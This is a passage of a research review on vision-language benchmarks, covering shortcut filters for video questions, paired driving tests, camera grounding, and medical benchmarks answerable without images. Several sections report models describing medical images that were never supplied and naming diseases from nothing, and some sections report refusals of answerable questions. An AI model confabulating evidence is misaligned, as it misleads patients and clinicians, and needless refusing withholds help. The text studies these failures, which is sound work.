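Korkut and colleagues then tried to find the individual questions responsible. Their Shortcut Score compares how well text-only models answer a question with how much the video helps VLMs:

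*S* = *T* − *V*

*T* is high if text-only models choose the correct option with confidence. For a question with *K* options, each text-only model contributes

1 − *H* / ln *K*

if its answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong. *H* is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the options. The contribution is 1 if the model puts all its probability on the correct option and close to 0 if it spreads it evenly. *T* is the average over three language models.

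*V* is high if the video makes the correct option more likely. Each VLM contributes

(*P*(correct | video) − *P*(correct | blind)) / (1 − 1/*K*),

and *V* is the average over two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers keep a question if *S* is at most 0.1.

Suppose a question has five options. One language model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, so it contributes 0.52. A second gives the correct option 0.6 and each of the others 0.1, so it contributes 0.24. The third is wrong and contributes 0. *T* is therefore about 0.25.

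With the video, the probability of the correct option rises from 0.50 to 0.54 in one VLM and falls from 0.60 to 0.48 in the other. Dividing these changes by 0.8 gives 0.05 and −0.15, so *V* is −0.05. *S* is then 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the question is removed. If the video had raised the probabilities from 0.40 to 0.72 and from 0.50 to 0.66, *V* would be 0.30 and *S* would be −0.05. The question would then be kept, even though two of the language models can answer it from the text.

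The score can also remove questions that contain no shortcut. Suppose all the language models are wrong, so *T* is 0, and the video misleads both VLMs, lowering the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.14. Then *V* is −0.2 and *S* is 0.2, and the filter removes the question because these two models misread the video. Dropping such questions automatically raises the two VLMs' visual gain, so their results are weak evidence of whether the filter works. Korkut and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a question may count as visual only because of what these models can see.

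### Testing the filter on another model

For this reason, Korkut and colleagues kept LLaVA-OneVision-8B out of the scoring and used it to compare three filters. One was B-Clean, run with the two VLMs that supplied *V*. Another, adapted from the filter behind MMStar, removes a question if more than one of four text-only language models gets it right.

| | Questions | Blind | With video | Visual gain |
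|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, unfiltered | 2,453 | 45.7% | 45.5% | −0.2 |
| MM-AU, vote | 1,252 | 31.5% | 31.8% | 0.3 |
| MM-AU, B-Clean | 701 | 15.0% | 23.5% | 8.6 |
| MM-AU, Shortcut Score | 836 | 30.4% | 37.8% | 7.4 |
| VRU-Accident, unfiltered | 6,000 | 50.1% | 63.0% | 12.9 |
| VRU-Accident, vote | 3,926 | 37.2% | 52.8% | 15.6 |
| VRU-Accident, B-Clean | 2,709 | 21.8% | 52.4% | 30.6 |
| VRU-Accident, Shortcut Score | 4,088 | 43.8% | 69.3% | 25.5 |

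On MM-AU, filtering by Shortcut Score lowered the blind gap from 25.70 to 10.38 points and raised the visual gain from −0.24 to 7.42. Removing questions at random would have left both unchanged on average. The visual gain of InternVL2.5-8B, which also took no part in the scoring, rose from −1.8 to 5.1. The filter therefore kept questions on which the video also helps models that were not used for scoring.

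Filtering removed two thirds of the test and still left a blind gap of ten points. Korkut and colleagues point out that the three text-only models fell to chance or below on the filtered questions. This is weak confirmation, because the filter used those models' correct answers to choose which questions to remove. On VRU-Accident, LLaVA-OneVision's blind gap fell by only a quarter, from 25.1 to 18.8 points.

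The visual gains for B-Clean in the table differ from the published ones (−19.91 on MM-AU and −10.65 on VRU-Accident), which are inconsistent with the accuracies reported alongside them. On VRU-Accident, −10.65 is exactly the accuracy with the video after filtering minus the accuracy with the video before filtering, so Korkut and colleagues probably subtracted the wrong number. They conclude from the published gains that B-Clean removes questions that need the video, but its correctly calculated gains are larger than those of the Shortcut Score.

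B-Clean's gain on MM-AU looks large partly because LLaVA-OneVision's blind accuracy on the remaining questions is below chance, so the gain doesn't make B-Clean the better filter. With the video, the model scored only 3.5 points above chance after B-Clean, compared with 17.8 points after filtering by Shortcut Score.

The score needs both parts. On MM-AU, filtering by *T* alone reduced the blind gap but couldn't make the average visual gain positive. Filtering by *V* alone raised the visual gain but also increased the blind gap and left very few questions. The cutoff of 0.1 has weaker support. Korkut and colleagues chose it by trying different values on the same two benchmarks, using SUTD-TrafficQA as a guide, and warn that it may not suit other data.

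### Shortcuts after fine-tuning

Further training can make a filtered test easier for a model to answer from the text. Korkut and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about traffic accidents, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The table shows the model's results on the filtered questions.

| | With video | Blind gap | Visual gain |
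|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, before training | 45.81% | 19.35 | 6.46 |
| MM-AU, fine-tuned | 47.37% | 24.02 | 3.35 |
| MM-AU, fine-tuned with DPO | 46.41% | 19.47 | 6.94 |
| VRU-Accident, before training | 67.39% | 12.21 | 30.18 |
| VRU-Accident, fine-tuned | 72.63% | 20.28 | 27.35 |
| VRU-Accident, fine-tuned with DPO | 67.61% | 12.52 | 30.09 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy with the video on both tests, but raised blind accuracy more. DPO returned the blind gap almost to its original size. It also undid most of the accuracy gain, so the model ended up performing about as it had on these questions before fine-tuning.

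On MM-AU, the larger blind gap may come from how the questions were filtered rather than from new shortcuts the model had learned. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the two VLMs that supplied *V*, so the filter tended to keep questions on which this model had given the correct answer a low probability without the video. Almost any change to the model would tend to bring its blind accuracy on those questions back toward its average. On the full MM-AU test, its blind gap barely changed, from 34.83 before fine-tuning to 34.87 after. A model that wasn't used in the filter would give a fairer test.

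The VRU-Accident figure has a different problem. The fine-tuned model's blind gap is listed as 20.28 on both the filtered and the full test. If both numbers were correct, the model's blind accuracy on the 1,912 removed questions would have dropped from about 60% to 45% with fine-tuning and then risen to 63% with DPO. More likely, one number was copied into the wrong place, in which case the true increase on the filtered questions is unknown.

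Fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen shortcuts. On SUTD-TrafficQA, it raised accuracy with the video from 43.5% to 47.6% and lowered the blind gap from 6.5 to 4.5 points, so the visual gain grew from 12.0 to 18.1 points. Korkut and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's similarity to the training data. The model may also have had less to learn from the text because SUTD-TrafficQA contains few text cues.

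Visual gain can also rise without any improvement in accuracy with the video. On VideoMME, fine-tuning on traffic questions raised the model's visual gain from 14.5 to 19.5 points because its blind accuracy fell from 39.1% to 34.1%, while its accuracy with the video stayed at 53.6%.

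## Driving tests in which the scene changes or the evidence is missing

The filters for accident questions discarded much of each test and still left a blind gap. A test can also link several items and give credit only if a model gets them all right, to keep predictable questions from inflating its score. Tests with complementary images do this, as do some driving tests from 2026. In one, the model must change its answer when the scene changes, and in another it must decline to answer when the cameras don't show enough.

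### An accident and a copy without it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CCTVBench*, started with real accident videos and generated a copy of each in which no accident happens. They worked in this direction because current video generators produce convincing normal traffic but struggle with crashes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Annotators mark which part of the real video to keep and which part to replace. They also record the vehicles involved and the main causes of the accident.
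2. Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, continues the scene from a few of the frames before the replaced part, with instructions to show smooth, normal traffic.
3. GPT-5 writes pairs of yes/no questions. One question in each pair describes what happened in the real video, and the other describes a plausible alternative that did not happen.
4. People check the results and discard videos with visible flaws and questions with unclear answers.

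In one real video, a black car and the car carrying the camera have a T-bone collision, in which one vehicle hits the side of the other. One question is about this collision, and its partner is about a rear-end collision. The correct answers are "yes" and "no" for the real video, and "no" to both for the generated copy. The benchmark has 305 scenes and 1,776 question pairs. Each pair gives four items, two questions for each of two videos, for a total of 7,104.

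The table compares three simple strategies with some of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Balanced accuracy gives "yes" and "no" items equal weight. The third column gives the share of questions about the real event that a model answered "yes" for the accident and "no" for the copy.

| | Balanced accuracy | All four answers | Real event, both videos | Copy, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
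| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "Yes" to the real event and "no" to the alternative, whatever the video | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 6.25% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.4% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 11.4% | 20.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 76.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58.5% | 6.6% | 20.0% | 21.8% |

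A model could follow the second strategy without any video if GPT-5's wording revealed which question described the real event. It would have a higher balanced accuracy than every model in the study but would fail every set of four.

GPT-5-mini did best on sets of four, but it got both answers about the real event right only slightly more often than coin flips would. Switching to the alternative question changed its answer for the accident video in 68.7% of cases, while switching to the other video changed its answer about the real event in only 36.7%.

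The comparison between commercial and open models is uneven because, to save money, Zhou and colleagues sent the commercial models all the questions about a video at once, which let these models compare the two questions in a pair. The tested models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Four types of failure

Zhou and colleagues sort the failed sets into four types:

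- **Positive omission:** the model answers "no" about the real event when it sees the accident.
- **Positive swap:** it answers "yes" to the alternative when it sees the accident.
- **Negative hallucination:** it answers "yes" to either question about the accident-free copy.
- **Mutual-exclusivity violation:** it answers "yes" to both questions about the same video.

A failed set can count as several types of failure. A model that always answers "yes" makes every type except omission, while one that always answers "no" makes only omissions. In road monitoring, an omission is a missed accident and a hallucination is a false alarm. GPT-5-nano mostly made omissions, whereas GPT-5-mini produced more hallucinations.

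Some models had more visual evidence than their answers revealed. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the score that a model gave to each possible answer by comparing the video with its partner:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with this video − α × score with the partner video

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's result on sets of four from 10.7% to 18.6% without further training. The model's scores must therefore have differed between the two videos in some cases where its answers were the same, as happened with LLaVA-1.5-13B on NaturalBench. A car on the road would not have an accident-free copy of the scene, so the method is more useful for diagnosis than for driving.

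### Cues in the generated videos

In CCTVBench, the answer to both questions about every generated video is "no". A model that recognized the generator's style could answer these items without looking for an accident. It would still have to choose between the two questions about the real video, but their wording might help. A blind test would miss the shortcut based on the generator's style, just as it would miss the date stamps in the earlier example.

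Zhou and colleagues checked for such cues by training a simple classifier to tell real videos from generated ones, using features from a small video-recognition network. It was right 53.6% of the time, close to chance, and they conclude that the generator left few traces. However, all the real videos show accidents and none of the generated copies do, so a classifier that could recognize accidents would have separated the two groups. The features apparently don't capture even the accident, so they could easily fail to capture subtler traces of the generator. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may remain because all the copies come from one generator.

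### When the model should decline to answer

DriveAnswer, a benchmark that Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das introduce in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, asks every question twice about the same nuScenes scene, with different evidence each time. The model must answer when it receives the camera views and moments it needs (strong evidence) and abstain when something essential is missing (weak evidence). For example, when asked whether a car is moving, it may see several moments, which is strong evidence, or only one, which is weak.

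When a question is about specific objects, all of those objects are still visible in 60.3% of the weak cases. A model therefore can't decide whether to abstain just by checking that the objects are there.

A pair counts as correct only if the model answers correctly when the evidence is strong and abstains when it is weak. The no-image row covers all 2,991 test pairs, while the other model rows cover 2,830 because the main evaluation leaves out questions about driving decisions.

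| | Correct with strong evidence | Abstains with weak evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always give the correct answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, no images | 3.31% | 99.36% | 3.08% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% |

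Without images, Gemma-4-12B would look nearly perfect if it were scored only on abstention, and even the average of its first two scores is 51.3%. But it rarely did both parts of the task, as its pair score of 3.08% shows. The model still received the questions and the list of cameras and times, so the low pair score also shows that this model couldn't solve the test from that text alone.

When given images, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained at very different rates depending on the type of question. On questions about whether something was moving, it abstained in only 1.7% of the weak cases and got 1.1% of pairs right. On questions that required evidence from another camera, it abstained in all the weak cases but also in 48.3% of the strong ones.

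It is sometimes reasonable to answer a motion question from a single image, since a car in a parking space is probably stationary. The benchmark counts such a guess as wrong because the image doesn't establish the answer. A reviewer agreed that the weak evidence was insufficient for 117 of 120 sampled questions. But a self-driving car has to keep making decisions when a camera view is incomplete, so an accurate probability may be more useful than a refusal.

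One small group of questions remained guessable: those about evidence that is missing at one moment but available at a nearby one. Gemma-4-12B answered 15 of these 29 questions correctly (51.72%) in the strong condition without images, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to remaining language priors. Their selection rule may also have contributed, because they accepted a question only if the nearby moment restored the evidence, which could make the answer predictable.

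The questions about driving decisions have a simpler prior, since "slow" is correct for 124 of the 161 in the test set. A program that always answers "slow" therefore scores 77.0% when the evidence is strong. The best of the five models scored 63.4%, and four of the five got no pairs right.

### What fine-tuning may have taught the models

Fine-tuning on pairs of strong and weak evidence raised Gemma-4-12B's pair score from 44.4% to 81.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 17.4% to 82.9%. Both models then abstained in over 98% of the cases with weak evidence.

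Part of this gain could come from a new shortcut. For motion questions, the strong version includes several moments and the weak version only one, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it receives a single moment, regardless of what the image shows. The no-image test wouldn't have revealed this, because it covered only Gemma-4-12B before fine-tuning. In the Zoox experiment, a blind test exposed the text cues only after fine-tuning. Repeating the no-image test on the fine-tuned models would show whether the same thing happened here.

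Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to draw boxes around the objects each answer depended on. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-4-12B got the pair and all its boxes right for 21.6% of questions. Training on answers and abstention raised this to 42.8%, and adding training on boxes raised it to 62.4%. The models drew the boxes in response to a separate request, so a correct box doesn't prove that the object influenced the answer.

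### Naming the camera that shows the evidence

In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test of whether models could identify their evidence. They showed each model six images taken at the same moment by cameras around a car and asked which image supported the answer. The 122 questions are about what caused a conflict between road users, what would happen under different conditions, or what someone is about to do. Apart from a few questions that no camera could answer, annotators kept only those for which one camera clearly gave the best evidence.

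| | Correct camera | Correct answer, given the right image | Camera and answer both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

These scores should be compared with the 72.1% that a model would get by always naming the front camera, which the breakdown by camera implies is correct for 88 of the 122 questions. Gemini and GPT-5.4 scored only two to five points higher than that, and the three open models scored lower. When the evidence was in a side camera's view, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini named the right camera only 46 to 58% of the time. None of the six models recognized more than once that a question could not be answered from any camera.

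Wang and colleagues also report that in 192 of 732 cases, a model chose the wrong camera but answered correctly, which they interpret as a sign of shortcuts. However, the model chose the camera in one run and answered the question in a separate run, where it received the correct image, so its correct answers are not evidence that it guessed.

A later contest used the same format. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks*, report that GPT-5.6 answered 91.5% of the 59 test questions correctly but named the right camera for only 74.6%, compared with 78.0% for the organizers' baseline. This ordinary camera score ranked the two in the wrong order. When every camera option had equal weight, GPT-5.6 scored 65.8% and the baseline scored 16.7%, or one sixth, the same as a program that always named one camera.

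A model could name the correct camera without having used it, by answering from the text and then picking the camera most likely to show such a scene. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested for this by taking cameras away. They divided the six cameras into two groups of three, only one of which included the camera with the evidence. Ten models answered 55 of the questions with each group and with all six cameras.

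In 59.3% of cases, a model gave the same answer with either group of cameras as with all six. Most answers therefore didn't require the camera that annotators had marked as decisive. The models may have relied on the text or on weaker evidence from other cameras. Javadov and colleagues also asked models with only three cameras whether seeing the others would change their answer. For the median combination of model and camera group, restoring the missing cameras changed 28.7% of answers, far more than the models had predicted.

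### Glare, fog and blur

Images can also lose information gradually. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) degraded driving images with glare, fog, motion blur or patches of blur that imitate a dirty lens. They tested five models with up to 10 billion parameters on four sets of driving questions. The table shows the effect of glare on two of these sets: 1,000 questions from DrivingVQA and 1,117 from a small version of nuScenes-QA.

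| | DrivingVQA, clear | DrivingVQA, glare | nuScenes-QA, clear | nuScenes-QA, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 56.4% | 42.1% | 29.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 44.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 45.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 36.4% |

On DrivingVQA, none of the four kinds of damage lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The models may still have used the images, since a road sign can remain readable in fog, and GPT-4o had gained 26 points from the DrivingVQA images in the earlier study. Mammen and colleagues didn't test the models without images, which would have shown whether they were using them. On nuScenes-QA, which asks more about counts, objects and directions, glare lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by about 5 to 13 points, so those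 models must have been using the images.

The models' confidence wasn't a reliable sign of these errors. For Qwen3.5-9B on nuScenes-QA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points under glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% with glare, although it got far fewer answers right with glare. A system that declined to answer only when its confidence was low would have kept answering.

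Mammen and colleagues also tried using a model's own attention to emphasize parts of the image, without retraining. On nuScenes-QA, this recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5-9B had lost to glare, but it lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy even on clear images.

### Whether better answers mean safer driving

Linked questions prevent a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but they still measure answers instead of driving. Asking what the driver should do doesn't solve this problem by itself. In *DriveAction*, where the correct answers come from drivers' actual maneuvers, removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.3%.

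*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares how well models answer questions with how well they drive. It tested 15 open models on 14,000 questions and had each model control a car in 100 simulated scenarios, including pedestrian encounters and sudden braking. The driving score multiplies route completion, safety and efficiency. Its rank correlation with the question scores was between 0.42 and 0.66, depending on the level of question. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores ranked the models in the same order.

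Models that answered better tended to drive better in the simulator, but the relationship was loose. InternVL3.5-2B, for example, came 14th on the questions and seventh in driving. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance. The combined driving score also rewards finishing the route efficiently, so the correlation doesn't show that better answers lead to fewer crashes, even in simulation.

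The relationship may be loose partly because a model can answer a question about an obstacle correctly and still fail to brake for it. Similarly, Alpamayo-1.5 registered obstacles but often hit them. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* that driving models depended on the images to different degrees when predicting a path and when driving in an interactive safety test.

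*Language2Drive* (2026) applies paired scoring to the driving itself. A model drives the same simulated scene twice, with a different instruction each time, and passes only if it follows both. The two instructions conflict, so a model that drives the same way regardless of the instruction fails. A model that passes could still drive unsafely in other situations.

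## Answering questions about medical images without seeing them

In medicine, an answer that ignores the image can do harm. A photo of a mole may fail to upload, or a hospital's software may fail to pass a scan to the model. A safe model would report that the image was missing and request it. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models of late 2025 often described the missing image instead, a response the researchers call a mirage.

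### Descriptions of missing images

Researchers wrote 200 questions that make sense only with an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and gave them to models without images. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. When asked what tissue a nonexistent slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

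The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases far more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely said an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the results don't show how often a model would invent a disease after an ordinary failed upload.

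In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that this skew comes from the training data. People collect images and ask about them because they show something noteworthy, so the image that accompanies a medical question most likely shows a visible problem. Visual priming bias has a similar origin.

### Medical benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then divided each model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. Averaged over six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical ones were the easiest to answer without images.

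Lucky guesses inflate this ratio most on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose 430 questions were all yes/no. A model that scores 75% with the images and flips a coin without them would keep two thirds of its accuracy. The other two medical benchmarks differ less clearly from general ones. For B-Clean, the researchers published counts of blind answers from three of the four models. By those counts, the three models kept an average of 63% of their accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 64% on the general benchmark MMMU-Pro.

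Medical questions also vary widely in how much they depend on images. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,579 questions with images from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. The table shows average scores for six commercial models on five of the exams.

| Exam | With images | Blind | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 87.5% | 81.8% | 5.7 |
| Dentist | 57.2% | 49.2% | 8.0 |
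| Radiological technologist | 60.6% | 33.3% | 27.3 |
| Pharmacist | 76.5% | 45.0% | 31.6 |
| Public health nurse | 72.2% | 32.4% | 39.8 |

Questions for physicians often describe the patient's condition in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan, although answering from a patient's history can be good medicine, since doctors use it too. The questions for public health nurses, of which there were only 36, mostly ask about charts and diagrams whose contents the text doesn't repeat. Eight models built specifically for medicine gained little from the images, between −1.0 and 7.5 points over all the exams.

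### A text-only model for chest X-ray questions

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do with text alone on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, which can't process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outscored all the frontier models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote convincing explanations that described X-rays it had never received.

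The result reveals a serious weakness in the dataset. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *ReXVQA*, used GPT-4o to write the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without the images. The training and test questions were written the same way, so they can share patterns, as with the templates of VSI-Bench. The language model is unlikely to have memorized the test, because the model came out about nine months before the dataset.

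Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to hidden cues in the text and the structure of the benchmark, but don't identify them. The model may have learned which findings GPT-4o tended to use as correct answers and which as distractors. About 73% of the questions test whether a finding is present or absent, so such a pattern would often help. Pal and colleagues had radiologists review samples of the questions for accuracy and clarity, but the checks they describe don't include testing whether a model could answer the questions without the images.

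The model would give the same answer about a healthy lung and a collapsed one if the question and options were the same, so the experiment doesn't show that it has any skill in reading X-rays. The test also differs from clinical work, where nobody supplies four options based on a report that already contains the answer.

The comparison with people is also limited. In the ReXVQA study, three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on a sample of 200 cases. They presumably hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source. MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, scored 83.8% on the same sample, which Pal and colleagues took as evidence that AI had surpassed expert readers. MedGemma may well have used the images, but its score can't establish that it did, because a text-only model can come first on this benchmark.

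### Leaving the image out silently or asking for a guess

In a blind test, researchers can leave the image out without telling the model, or they can say that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. For the first, they used the normal prompt, which included an instruction to answer from the image. For the second, they added that the image was no longer there and asked for a best guess with a reason.

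GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. If the prompt made no difference, a split that uneven would arise only about once in 1,000 tries. Screening questions by asking for guesses, as RefineBot did for MicroVQA, can therefore miss shortcuts.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were present, but reasons more conservatively when told to guess. The scores alone can't confirm this. Telling a model that the image is missing may make it more cautious, so that it rejects a likely answer or declines to choose one. Asking for a reason could also have affected its answers. They tested only one model this way, so the size of the effect in others is unknown.

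Refusals can reverse the effect. When Xun and colleagues left out the images without asking for guesses, GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20.3% of the questions. When they told it to guess on questions it had refused, it answered nearly all and got 24.5% right, slightly above the roughly 20% expected from random guessing. Its visual gain is 23.1 points if refusals count as wrong, 18.1 if they are scored at the accuracy of its guesses, and 12.2 if the refused questions are left out.

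Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer without the images. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which asks about several views of a scene, three models never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A blind test is therefore more informative if it uses both prompts and reports refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Stress tests of medical benchmarks

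In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran a wider set of tests on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They report that removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

They then chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many asked only for the diagnosis. GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly from the text alone, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer.

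To see where the correct answers came from, the researchers replaced the distractors one at a time with options from other questions. The table shows GPT-5's results.

| Distractors replaced | With image | Blind | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% | 28.6 |
| One | 69.7% | 33.1% | 36.6 |
| Two | 73.7% | 29.2% | 44.5 |
| Three | 86.3% | 24.3% | 62.0 |
| All four | 90.9% | 20.0% | 70.9 |

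GPT-5 did no better than chance without the image when all the distractors were replaced. The correct option was still there, so GPT-5 must have relied on the original distractors. It may have memorized the published questions, or the original options together may have suggested the answer, for instance if the distractors were all diseases similar to the correct one.

Borrowed distractors also lowered blind accuracy in the Zoox experiment, but accuracy with the video fell too, whereas GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose. Random options are easy to rule out once a model can see what kind of image it has. Replacing the original distractors removed the text cues but also made the test much easier for a model that sees the image, so it would be better to borrow diagnoses that could plausibly fit the image.

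In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong answer choice, making that choice correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They see this as a sign that models depend on memorized links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept its original answers and scored at most 16.7%, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image in at least 35% of cases. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop.

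### Whether the answers depend on the image

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) examined how training affects a model's use of medical images. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions from four benchmarks, asking each question with the correct image, a blank image and a random image from the same benchmark. Two of the versions had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions.

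| Medical training | Correct image | Blank image | Visual gain | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 43.5% | 13.0 | 48.2% |
| Text-only questions | 56.2% | 44.7% | 11.5 | 50.0% |
| Questions with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 12.5 | 39.8% |

Training on questions with images raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but accuracy with blank images rose by slightly more. The trained model was also less likely to change its answer when given a different image. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so the lower rate of changed answers is the stronger result.

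An answer can stay the same after the image is replaced even if the model used both images, because two scans can both show a normal liver, and "yes" would then be correct for both. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same were produced without using the image at all. In a clearer example of failure, they replaced an abdominal scan with a chest X-ray, and the model trained on text wrote that chest X-rays don't show the liver well, then answered that the liver looked normal.

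Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of such answers inside two open models while the image was present. They labeled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and as not mirage-like if the model instead responded that it needed the image. On VQA-RAD, a simple classifier that used the models' internal signals distinguished the two kinds of answers with 72 to 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 59 to 62%.

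Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. Sometimes a model answers from patterns in the text, and sometimes it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. If so, better questions would help only with the first cause. Ben-Levi and colleagues' labels are also imperfect because, as Hao and Floresca (2026) point out in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, a model could read an X-ray correctly and happen to give the same answer without it.

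### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. In the usual training, the most that a model can gain from the image is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer *A* given the question *Q*, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is what remains once the model also has the image *V*. Suppose the image settles every answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss. If 95% of the answers are "no", it adds only 0.20, so training gives the model much less reason to look. The usual training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do with them.

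Their remedy includes training the model on the same question paired with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model is trained to answer only when the image is correct and to decline otherwise. Across 15 versions of ten models, the share of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also sometimes declined when the image was correct. Across four training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5–25% of cases.

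The remaining mirages mostly involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. In a hospital, a mix-up may attach one patient's chest X-ray to a question about another's. If the question makes sense for both X-rays, even a model that examines the image carefully can't detect that it belongs to the wrong patient.
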